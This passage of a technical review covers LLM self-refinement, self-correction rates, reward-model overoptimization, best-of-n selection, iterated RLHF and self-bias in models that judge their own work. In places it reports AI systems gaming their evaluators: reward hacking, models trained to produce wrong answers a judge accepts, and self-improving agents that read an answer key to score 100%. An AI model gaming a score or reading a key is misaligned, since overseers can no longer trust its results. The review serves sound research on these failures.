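| 2 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 76.7 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 75.3 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 75.8 | 0.97 | 0.11 |

CL rose across rounds and CS fell by more than half, so the model turned fewer right answers wrong and fewer wrong answers right. Using the rates from round 1, the formula predicts 73.4% accuracy after round 4, but actual accuracy was 75.8%. Over the four rounds, accuracy lost 18.3 points from right answers becoming wrong and gained 15.8 from wrong answers becoming right, for a net loss of 2.5 points. Some problems may have switched more than once.

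Liu and colleagues also tested CRITIC, which runs the model's program and includes the result in the feedback. The first round was no better: it spoiled 7.3% and repaired 4.9%. Later rounds did less damage. Running a program can reveal that it crashes, but may not reveal that it solves the wrong problem.

### How accuracy can rise and then fall

With constant rates and α between 0 and 1, accuracy can only rise or fall towards the limit, so the formula can't produce a curve that peaks. Averaging over questions with different rates can produce a peak, even if the rates for each question never change.

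Suppose revision raises accuracy on half the questions from 0.4 towards 0.8, with an α of 0.2, and lowers it on the other half from 0.9 towards 0.3, with an α of 0.9. The gains come faster than the losses because a lower α means faster change.

| Questions | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half that revision helps | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.784 | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
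| Half that revision harms | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.786 | 0.737 | 0.694 | 0.654 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.785 | 0.767 | 0.747 | 0.727 | 0.55 |

Average accuracy peaks in round 2, and by round 11 it is below that of the first draft. A researcher who measured only round 1 would get a CL of 0.90 and a CS of 0.55 for the whole set and predict an accuracy limit of 0.85, but the real limit is 0.55. In round 2, the CS would drop to 0.42 because most of the questions that are easy to repair would already be right. The same effect could explain part of the fall in GPT-3.5's CS.

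*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-state model but estimates its rates separately for each question. Further rounds should raise accuracy on a question if the model's first-try accuracy is below that question's limit, and lower it if first-try accuracy is above the limit. The system uses this rule to skip revision where it would probably lower accuracy.

Average rates can mislead when the difficulty of the problems changes. In an experiment by Reitich, Mistral answered arithmetic problems after seeing Llama 3.2's worked solutions, and Reitich used rates from one set of problems to predict accuracy on another. The predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when both sets had the same mix of difficulty levels. The error grew to 7.1 points when the new set contained problems of only one level, and using separate rates for each level reduced it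 to 3.8.

A peak in a published curve could come from a mixture or from rates that worsen from round to round. Telling the two apart requires results for individual questions, which many studies don't publish.

### Counts of spoiled answers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (October 2023). Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review and criticise their answers, then answer again, without outside feedback. One of their tests was CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

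| Model and test | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 problems right at first and 183 after one round of revision. Reitich calculated from these published totals that the round corrected between zero and nine answers and made between eight and 17 right answers wrong, since only nine were wrong to begin with.

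Earlier experiments found large gains partly because they stopped revision once the model's answer matched the known one, so the model could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 84.3%. This rule makes CL = 1, so further rounds cannot lower accuracy.

A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work showing that prompted models could correct themselves on general tasks using only their own feedback. Newer models do better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, 2026) gave five models one round of revision. The pooled results improved on every benchmark, but the models also changed some right answers to wrong ones, and some did so often. The table gives percentages of all questions. SAT problems ask for true-or-false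 values that satisfy a logical formula, and BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

| Model and test | First answer | Repaired | Spoiled | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
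| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its score rose because it started with few right answers and many wrong ones it could fix. With multiple-choice questions this hard, many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a second guess would easily replace with a wrong answer.

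Even closely related current models can differ in how many errors they correct and how many they introduce. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulation matter for the choice it recommends. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. Sol's judgement score rose by 12 points and Terra's by only one.

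In Zhang's tests on GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before revision and the same 533 after. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fell from 1,220 right answers to 1,216 because it corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 right ones to wrong. Across Zhang's tests, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning.

Revision can also break working code. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from another model, it broke 100.

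### Why models change correct answers

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. A little arithmetic shows where revision leads when a model has no such judgement at all. Suppose it changes a fraction e of its answers whether they are right or wrong, and picks a new answer at random from the other options. With k options, CL is 1 − e and CS is e/(k − 1), so

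Upp = [e/(k − 1)] / [e + e/(k − 1)] = 1/k.

If a model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, repeated revision would lower its accuracy to chance, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 20% for questions with five options. Revising less often would slow the decline but wouldn't change where it ends. Real models usually have some ability to tell right from wrong, so their accuracy levels off above chance.

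Models also edit because they are prompted to. One prompt Huang and colleagues used was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." This wording presupposes that there are problems, and a model trained to follow instructions is likely to produce some. If the model criticises right and wrong answers equally often, its criticism doesn't show which ones need changing.

GPT-3.5, for example, changed its correct answers to two questions into wrong ones. The first question was how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. The model correctly answered $75. When asked to find problems, it again worked out that he spends $2.50 a day, but multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and changed its answer to $37.50. The other question was what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword would result in. The model correctly chose "puncture wound", then objected that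 fencers normally use blunted swords and switched to "competition".

In an example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was asked whether a honey bee can sting a human more than once. It correctly answered no, because the bee loses its stinger and dies. Its review marked the answer as accurate but incomplete because it left out other bees. The revised answer repeated that a honey bee can sting a human only once, but added that bumblebees can sting repeatedly and concluded that the answer was "true". The fact about bumblebees was correct but irrelevant to the question.

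Multiple-choice questions make such switches easy because the wrong options often look relevant. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA halved in round 1. If CL and CS were constant across rounds, the small recovery in round 2 would mean that CL was lower than CS, so the model was more likely to end a round with the right answer if it had started with a wrong one. This might happen if the prompt mainly pushed the model to change its answer.

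Better prompt wording can reduce the damage. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to check whether its answer was correct and explain why, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 0.5 points, compared with 3.5 points in round 1 under the default prompt. Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ, using the same first answers from 11 models. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral wording. More forceful instructions to switch answers led the models to fix more wrong answers but spoil even more right ones. *Confidence v.s. Critique* also found that changing the prompt involved a trade-off between keeping right answers (CL) and correcting wrong ones (CS).

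A judge can cause needless edits even when the generator would have left the answer alone. *ExeCRE* (2026) examined correction methods for code written by GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two existing methods, TextGrad and ConTested, flagged many correct programs as faulty. Some of the resulting edits were harmless, but accuracy with ConTested stayed below that of the first drafts.

Models spoil fewer right answers when they can check them step by step. On the SAT problems used by Stav and colleagues, a model can substitute its values into the formula and see whether each part is true. No model spoiled more than 2.1% of all answers on these problems, compared with up to 13.25% on the other question-answering tests. Across BBEH tasks, the gain from revision also tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), though the verifiability ratings came from other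 language models.

In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. There is no single correct clue to check against. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models' scores rose, so overediting isn't inevitable in this game.

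## How optimizing an imperfect score leads to lower quality

When a language model refines an essay or a piece of advice, the only measure of quality available is usually a judge's score. Even if the judge is accurate on average, the drafts with the highest scores tend to be ones it overrates, and raising the score far enough can lower true quality.

### Choosing the best of n drafts

The simplest way to optimize a score is best-of-n selection. The generator writes n separate drafts without revising them, the judge scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Increasing n optimizes the score more strongly, as extra rounds of refinement can, but its effect is easier to analyze mathematically.

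As before, a draft's score s is its true quality q plus the judge's error e. Suppose that q and e vary independently from draft to draft and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero. If σq and σe are their standard deviations, the expected quality of a draft with score s is

E[q | s] = s · σq² / (σq² + σe²).

Selection depends only on the scores, so the same fraction applies to the selected draft. If the errors are as large as the spread in quality, the fraction is one half, so the selected draft's expected quality is half its expected score. The table gives both in standard deviations of quality, measured from the average draft.

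| Drafts (n) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

Going from 4 to 16 drafts adds 0.52 to true quality, and going from 16 to 64 adds 0.41 but takes four times as many extra drafts. Returns diminish but never become negative. A less accurate judge only makes the gains smaller. Even when the judge's errors are three times as large as the spread in quality, the draft it scores highest out of 16 is still 0.56 better than average.

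Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value and pays too much. In the simple model, the winning draft is worse than its score suggests, but still better than a draft picked at random. Gao and colleagues point out that if independent noise of this kind were the only problem, quality would always rise with the score. In their experiments, quality eventually fell, so at least one of the model's assumptions must have been wrong.

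### What makes quality fall

The judge's errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Enormous errors are then far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose draft quality is normally distributed and the judge is perfect, except that each draft has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a huge random bonus unrelated to its quality. With 16 drafts, a bonus is unlikely, and the expected quality of the top-scoring draft is about 1.74 standard deviations above average. This rises to 2.27 with 100 drafts, then falls to 1.19 with 1,000. With 5,000, at least one draft almost certainly gets a bonus, so the top-scoring draft is on average about as good as one picked at random.

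Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns expected quality to its average before selection, but not below it. With light-tailed, independent errors and no upper limit on quality, expected quality keeps rising. They also showed that limiting KL divergence gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors, because a model can raise its average score enormously by very rarely producing an overrated output.

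The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have this problem. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings of text found only modest scores, on strings the Llama model would almost never write. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the researchers doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

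A judge's errors can also grow as drafts become less like the text it was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers in which longer was always better. The model learns to reward length and keeps doing so for answers far longer than any in its training data, even though extra length no longer improves them. They expect this kind of failure to be the main cause of the declines they measured.

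In other cases, a draft can reach the top scores only by getting worse. Khalaf and colleagues built an artificial example from 60,000 responses to one prompt. The judge was accurate for most of them, but among those with the highest scores, a higher score meant lower quality. If this problem affects the top 5% of scores, the chance that the highest-scoring draft falls in that range is 19% with 4 drafts, 56% with 16 and 92% with 50. When choosing from about 50 drafts, a rule that sometimes picked lower-scoring drafts gave about 10% higher quality than always picking the highest-scoring one.

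According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges that lack a reference answer can rate how plausible an answer looks rather than whether it is correct, and models trained against them learn to produce wrong answers that they accept. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before grading, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%.

### The laws fitted by Gao and colleagues

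Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it marked the answer it scored higher. The researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a generator against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator's weights to raise its proxy score. As they optimized, they tracked the gold score.

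Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator to the optimized one, and R(d) the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α measures how much optimization improves quality at first, and β measures how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

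With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of drafts, so we can use it to convert distances into numbers of drafts.

| Drafts (n) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
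| 22,000 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

In this example, the first 16 drafts produce about four-fifths of the possible gain. Quality falls slowly after the peak because d grows only with the square root of log n, so someone choosing among a few dozen drafts would see diminishing returns but no decline. With a worse judge, the peak would come after far fewer drafts. If β were 0.5, it would come at d = 1, or about six drafts.

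Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their errors lowered quality less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

The two formulas can't be used to compare the methods at equal d, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

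Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might fail for models that can actively manipulate the judge, which their own models could not do. Current systems can do something close to this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that found and read the answer key. These runs scored 100% on each of six test suites, while runs that didn't use the key scored between 35.3% and 88.9%, a jump that no smooth curve in d would predict.

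### Later tests of the rise and fall

The reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods that train a generator directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula fitted its results with half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, so this test also relied on another model's opinion.

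In a theoretical analysis, Khalaf and colleagues state that under best-of-n and similar methods, expected quality changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases, but they state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose drafts are good if they score between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and bad otherwise. The chance that the highest-scoring draft is good rises from 49% with one draft to 92% with five, falls to about 10% with 1,000, and rises to nearly 100% with 100,000.

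They also trained small proxy models on a gold model's preferences and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs quality rose and then fell, and adjusting n or softening the selection prevented the fall. Finding the right setting requires some true scores, because one can't tell from the proxy score that quality has passed its peak.

More training data for the judge should move the peak further out, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain available from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K. It grows roughly as

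√min(log M, K).

The K part gives the same square-root growth as the first term in the laws of Gao and colleagues. The log M part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the expected highest value among that many draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons provide no more information for further optimization.

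In this theory, gains level off but don't fall, because the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality from its data. Quality declines only if the proxy overrates the answers that optimization favors, as real reward models often do.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so this case doesn't show which of the two forms is correct. Growth in proportion to √M or M fitted far worse. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%.

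Quality also rose and then fell in a recent model trained on realistic tasks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps against fixed reward models for counseling and for creative writing. The reward scores kept climbing, but the score on a separate counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the score on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". An occasional "Okay" is harmless, but the reward model scored each reply separately, so it could not penalize the repetition.

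Other evidence supports the idea that scoring errors near the top of the scale do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) used rubrics, or lists of criteria, to score answers about health and finance. With the initial rubrics, quality peaked early and then dropped quickly. Improving the rubrics by comparing varied, excellent answers delayed the decline. A judge's average accuracy on ordinary drafts can therefore be a poor guide to how far a model can optimize for its scores before quality falls.

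### Weights, selection and prompts

Best-of-n raises a score by changing which output the user receives, reinforcement learning by changing the model's weights, and a third method by changing the text the model sees. Wahi (2026) compares all three in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. In that comparison, the system edits prompts and then reuses them for many inputs, whereas a self-refinement loop normally discards its drafts and criticisms after one answer.

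Training, selection and prompt editing can all exploit the same error in a judge. If the judge overrates long answers, training can make the model wordier, selection can favor its longest drafts, and an edited prompt can tell it to elaborate. In an example that Wahi takes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an edited prompt led the model to fill its explanations with vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects. Checking the judge beforehand might not have revealed how unreliable it was. In tests on code, it agreed with reference labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

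The methods differ in how easily someone can limit the change. With best-of-n, the number of drafts sets an upper limit on KL divergence from the generator. In training, a penalty can discourage the model from changing too much. Limiting a prompt's length doesn't usefully limit divergence, because a short instruction can change the output far more than a long one. But people can read a prompt and undo an edit, which is much harder with weights.

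Limiting KL divergence limits how much the judge's average error can change. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width w, a divergence of K can change the average error by at most w√(K/2), which is 0.1 for w = 1 and K = 0.02. But a larger divergence isn't necessarily worse. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely, worthless outputs, where the judge overrates only the second, by one point. Raising the probability of the first output to 70% reduces the average overrating from 0.33 to 0.15, with a divergence of 0.28. Raising the probability of the second to 40% instead increases the average overrating to 0.40, even though the divergence is only 0.013.

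In a larger example, Wahi imagines a model with five possible outputs and two faulty judges to show how all three methods are affected by where an error occurs.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

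Average true quality is 0.31 at the start. Judge A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Best-of-n at first selects the good output c more often, and quality reaches 0.68 at n = 8. With thousands of drafts, e almost always appears and gets the highest score, so quality falls to 0.10. Under a mathematical stand-in for weight training, quality rises to 0.67, then drops to 0.40 at the strongest setting. The stand-in for prompt editing can change the probabilities only in a restricted way, and quality ends at 0.60.

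Judge B overrates the most common output, a, so selection and weight training lower quality from the start, and the restricted prompt reduces it to 0.04. The restriction helped with judge A, but it doesn't protect against a judge that overrates an output the model already produces often. These are exact calculations for an invented case, and they don't show which method is safer in practice.

Real systems often combine the methods, and an error that one method exploits can pass to the next. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B model trained repeatedly on its own sampled solutions to math problems. With 16 samples per problem, the model did well early on but then overfit. According to the paper, drawing more samples produced more solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the model then learned from them.

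### Treating a refinement round as a step

The laws of Gao and colleagues might apply to self-refinement if each round can be treated as a step along d. If each round added 0.5 to d, the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.2 would give returns of 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 in the first five rounds, and −0.05 in the sixth. This pattern resembles a loop that helps for a few rounds and then does harm.

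Self-refinement most resembles best-of-n when a fixed numerical score guides each round. In *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025), the generator writes several candidates and a reward model scores them. The generator then turns the results into written advice for the next set. Selection and rewriting both push towards a higher score, so the reward model's errors can accumulate in much the same way as in best-of-n.

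Shrinking gains are only weak support for the analogy. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found them in all three models it tested, while costs rose by about the same amount each round. But gains also shrink when each round fixes a constant share of the wrong answers and spoils a constant share of the right ones, even when no score is being optimized. Under the best-of-n law, equal steps along d would make the gains shrink by the same amount each time. The code-optimization gains in *Self-Refine* do not fit this pattern well, because they dropped sharply after round 1 and then stayed the same.

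None of these experiments measured how far each round moves the distribution of answers. That would require comparing the probability that refinement produces an answer, summed over all the drafts and criticisms that could lead to it, with the probability of the same answer as a first draft. The distance could differ greatly between rounds, and the distances don't necessarily add up. The KL divergence from the first draft to the third can be larger than the sum of the two steps between them, or the third draft can return to something close to the first.

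The formula also assumes that α is positive, which means the first small step of optimization always raises quality. Many models lose accuracy in the first round of self-refinement, so the formula could describe them only with a negative α. When the judge gives only written criticism, there may be no single score for the rounds to optimize, because the generator may be responding to a different complaint each time.

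It's still reasonable to infer from the analogy that repeatedly favoring revisions one judge scores highly will tend to exploit that judge's errors, which can make quality peak and then fall. But the values of α and β from best-of-n or reinforcement learning can't predict the round in which quality peaks.

### Refreshing the judge between cycles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the generator to produce answers that this model scores higher. In each retraining cycle of iterated RLHF, developers collect new preferences on the latest generator's answers, use them to train a new reward model, and optimize the generator again.

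Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate how much this might help. If a total distance d is split into k equal steps, each with a fresh reward model, the gain is k times the gain of a step of length d/k:

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing the judge therefore adds βd log k over k cycles. Each new cycle adds less than the one before, since log k rises by 0.69 with the second cycle, 0.41 with the third and 0.29 with the fourth. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up. It must fail at some point, because otherwise the gains would grow without limit as cycles were added.

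Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four cycles. In each cycle, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of people, labelled pairs of the current generator's answers to 1,000 instructions. The generator had 410 million parameters, and the main proxies had 70 million.

The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each cycle, and gold scores rose. In the first cycle, gold scores collapsed and became negative once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, versions that restarted from the original generator each cycle kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. For most versions, the gains levelled off after about three cycles, and slight overoptimization remained after four.

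Wolf and colleagues got better results when they trained each reward model on the preferences from all cycles so far than when they used only the latest ones or a sample. Restarting the generator from its original weights in each cycle was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the latest generator, one that had learned to exploit a reward model often failed to recover under the next, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in cycles three and four.

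*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) also showed the value of fresh labels. Its method periodically collected new preferences on a model's current answers and used them to update the judge, which then labelled many more answers for training. With the same total number of true preferences, it performed better or improved faster than methods with a fixed judge on three simple text-generation tasks. Without new labels, the judge became less reliable as the model's answers changed.

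A self-refinement loop with a fixed judge does not correct the judge's errors. Asking the judge again gives no new information about what the user wants, so an answer it overrates in round 2 will probably still look good to it in round 6. The plateau after three RLHF cycles therefore has a different cause from a plateau after three rounds of self-refinement. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, gains shrank as the judge became more accurate, leaving fewer errors to correct. With a fixed judge, gains can shrink while its errors remain, and the judge's score may keep rising after true quality has begun to fall.

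Updating a reward model helps only if the update covers the errors that the generator will exploit next. Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on the bad habits they had found, but the generator still learned to exploit it. Using a separate model to look for new ones every five steps and add penalties for them during training worked better. This raised the final counseling score from 3.37 to 3.80 and the writing score from 54.8 to 60.5, although both were still slightly below their peaks.

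## What happens when one model both writes and judges

In basic self-refinement, the judge is the same model as the generator with a different prompt. This is convenient and avoids the expense of a second model, but it makes the proxy score less reliable. A model that misreads a question while answering it may misread it the same way while checking the answer. If it introduces a mistake as an improvement, it will probably also score that mistake as an improvement. The bad edits that survive tend to be the ones the model misjudges in both roles.

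Suppose a draft has ten errors, and the judge can detect eight of them. Each round fixes half of the remaining detectable errors and adds one error that the judge can't detect. Round 4 fixes the last detectable error.

| Errors | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge can detect | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge misses | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
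| Total | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The number of errors the judge finds falls to zero, but the true number stops falling after round 2 and starts rising in round 5. If rewriting added no hidden errors, the total would level off at two and further rounds would do no harm. A judge that misses different errors could catch some of those in the second row.

### The essay-editing experiment

In 2024, Pan and colleagues tested for this problem with 23 human-written college application essays. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 edited each essay for five rounds, with the same model acting as both author and judge. In each round, the judge wrote feedback and gave scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality. The author then used the feedback and scores to rewrite the essay.

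To measure true quality, the researchers hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each version using the same rubric, and no annotator graded two versions from the same series of edits. The researchers also used an "offline" judge, which was the same model but received only one essay at a time and did not influence the editing.

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then rated the rewritten essays much higher than the annotators did. In the last round, human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the last few rounds.

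One of the paper's sample essays is about a student whose choral speaking team doesn't turn up for practice. The original ends with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The judge asked for deeper reflection, so the author added general remarks about trust and collaboration, and eventually cut the joke. The judge's five sub-scores added up to 29 out of 50 for the original and 38, 43, 40 and 43 for the next four versions. The second and third of those four versions have the same text but scored 43 and 40, so some of the variation in scores is noise.

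The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores depended heavily on how much context the judge shared with the author. The author and the judge were each given either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of edits per model. When both had the same number of rounds, the GPT-3.5 judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they had different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. The offline judge was the same model, but its scores also stayed close to the human scores.

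Using one model for both roles was therefore not enough to inflate the scores. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and judge working from the same text misread the rubric in the same way. That fits the results, though it's odd that showing extra rounds to only one of them helps. With 23 essays per combination, the test may have missed smaller gaps. No other model acted as judge, so the experiment can't show whether a different model reading the same conversation would have been more reliable.

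The effect was weaker with GPT-4. It also gave higher scores than the human annotators did, but the annotators' scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Pan and colleagues took this to suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

### Measuring self-bias

Self-bias is a model's tendency to rate its own output above its true quality. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured it in two ways. If a model gives its i-th output the score sᵢ, and the output's true quality is qᵢ, the mean bias over n outputs is

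Bias = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − qᵢ).

A mean of zero can hide lopsided errors, so they also used distance skewness. With xᵢ = sᵢ − qᵢ, and both sums taken over all pairs of outputs,

dSkew = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|.

Distance skewness is 0 when a judge's scoring errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when the judge is wrong by the same amount in the same direction every time. If a judge overrates one output by three points and underrates three others by one point each, the mean bias is zero but the distance skewness is 1 − 24/36, or about 0.33.

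Xu and colleagues tested six models on translation, writing with required words, and mathematics, with up to ten rounds of refinement. For translation from Yoruba to English, a graduate student rated 50 first drafts and 50 final versions from each of three models. The scale ran from −25 to 0, where 0 meant a perfect translation.

| Model | Mean bias, first draft | Mean bias, round 10 | Skewness, first draft | Skewness, round 10 |
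|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but it started so high that it had little room to grow. None of the three models' translations measurably improved. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes as one about rats that had developed it. Two rounds of refinement changed the wording but did not fix this mistake. GPT-4 scored the three versions −11, −10 and 0, while the human scores were −11, −12 and −11.

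Some of this growth in bias comes from selection, because the loop kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Best-of-n selection also increases bias, without any rewriting. When Llama-2 7B chose one of 32 of its own translations, its bias was 20.9, compared with 8.75 for a single translation.

Familiar style may also contribute to this bias. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase another system's translations. Quality fell, but the models tended to treat their paraphrases as improvements, so their bias rose. Refinement did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure. A judge that overvalues these qualities could mistake a smoother translation for a more accurate one.

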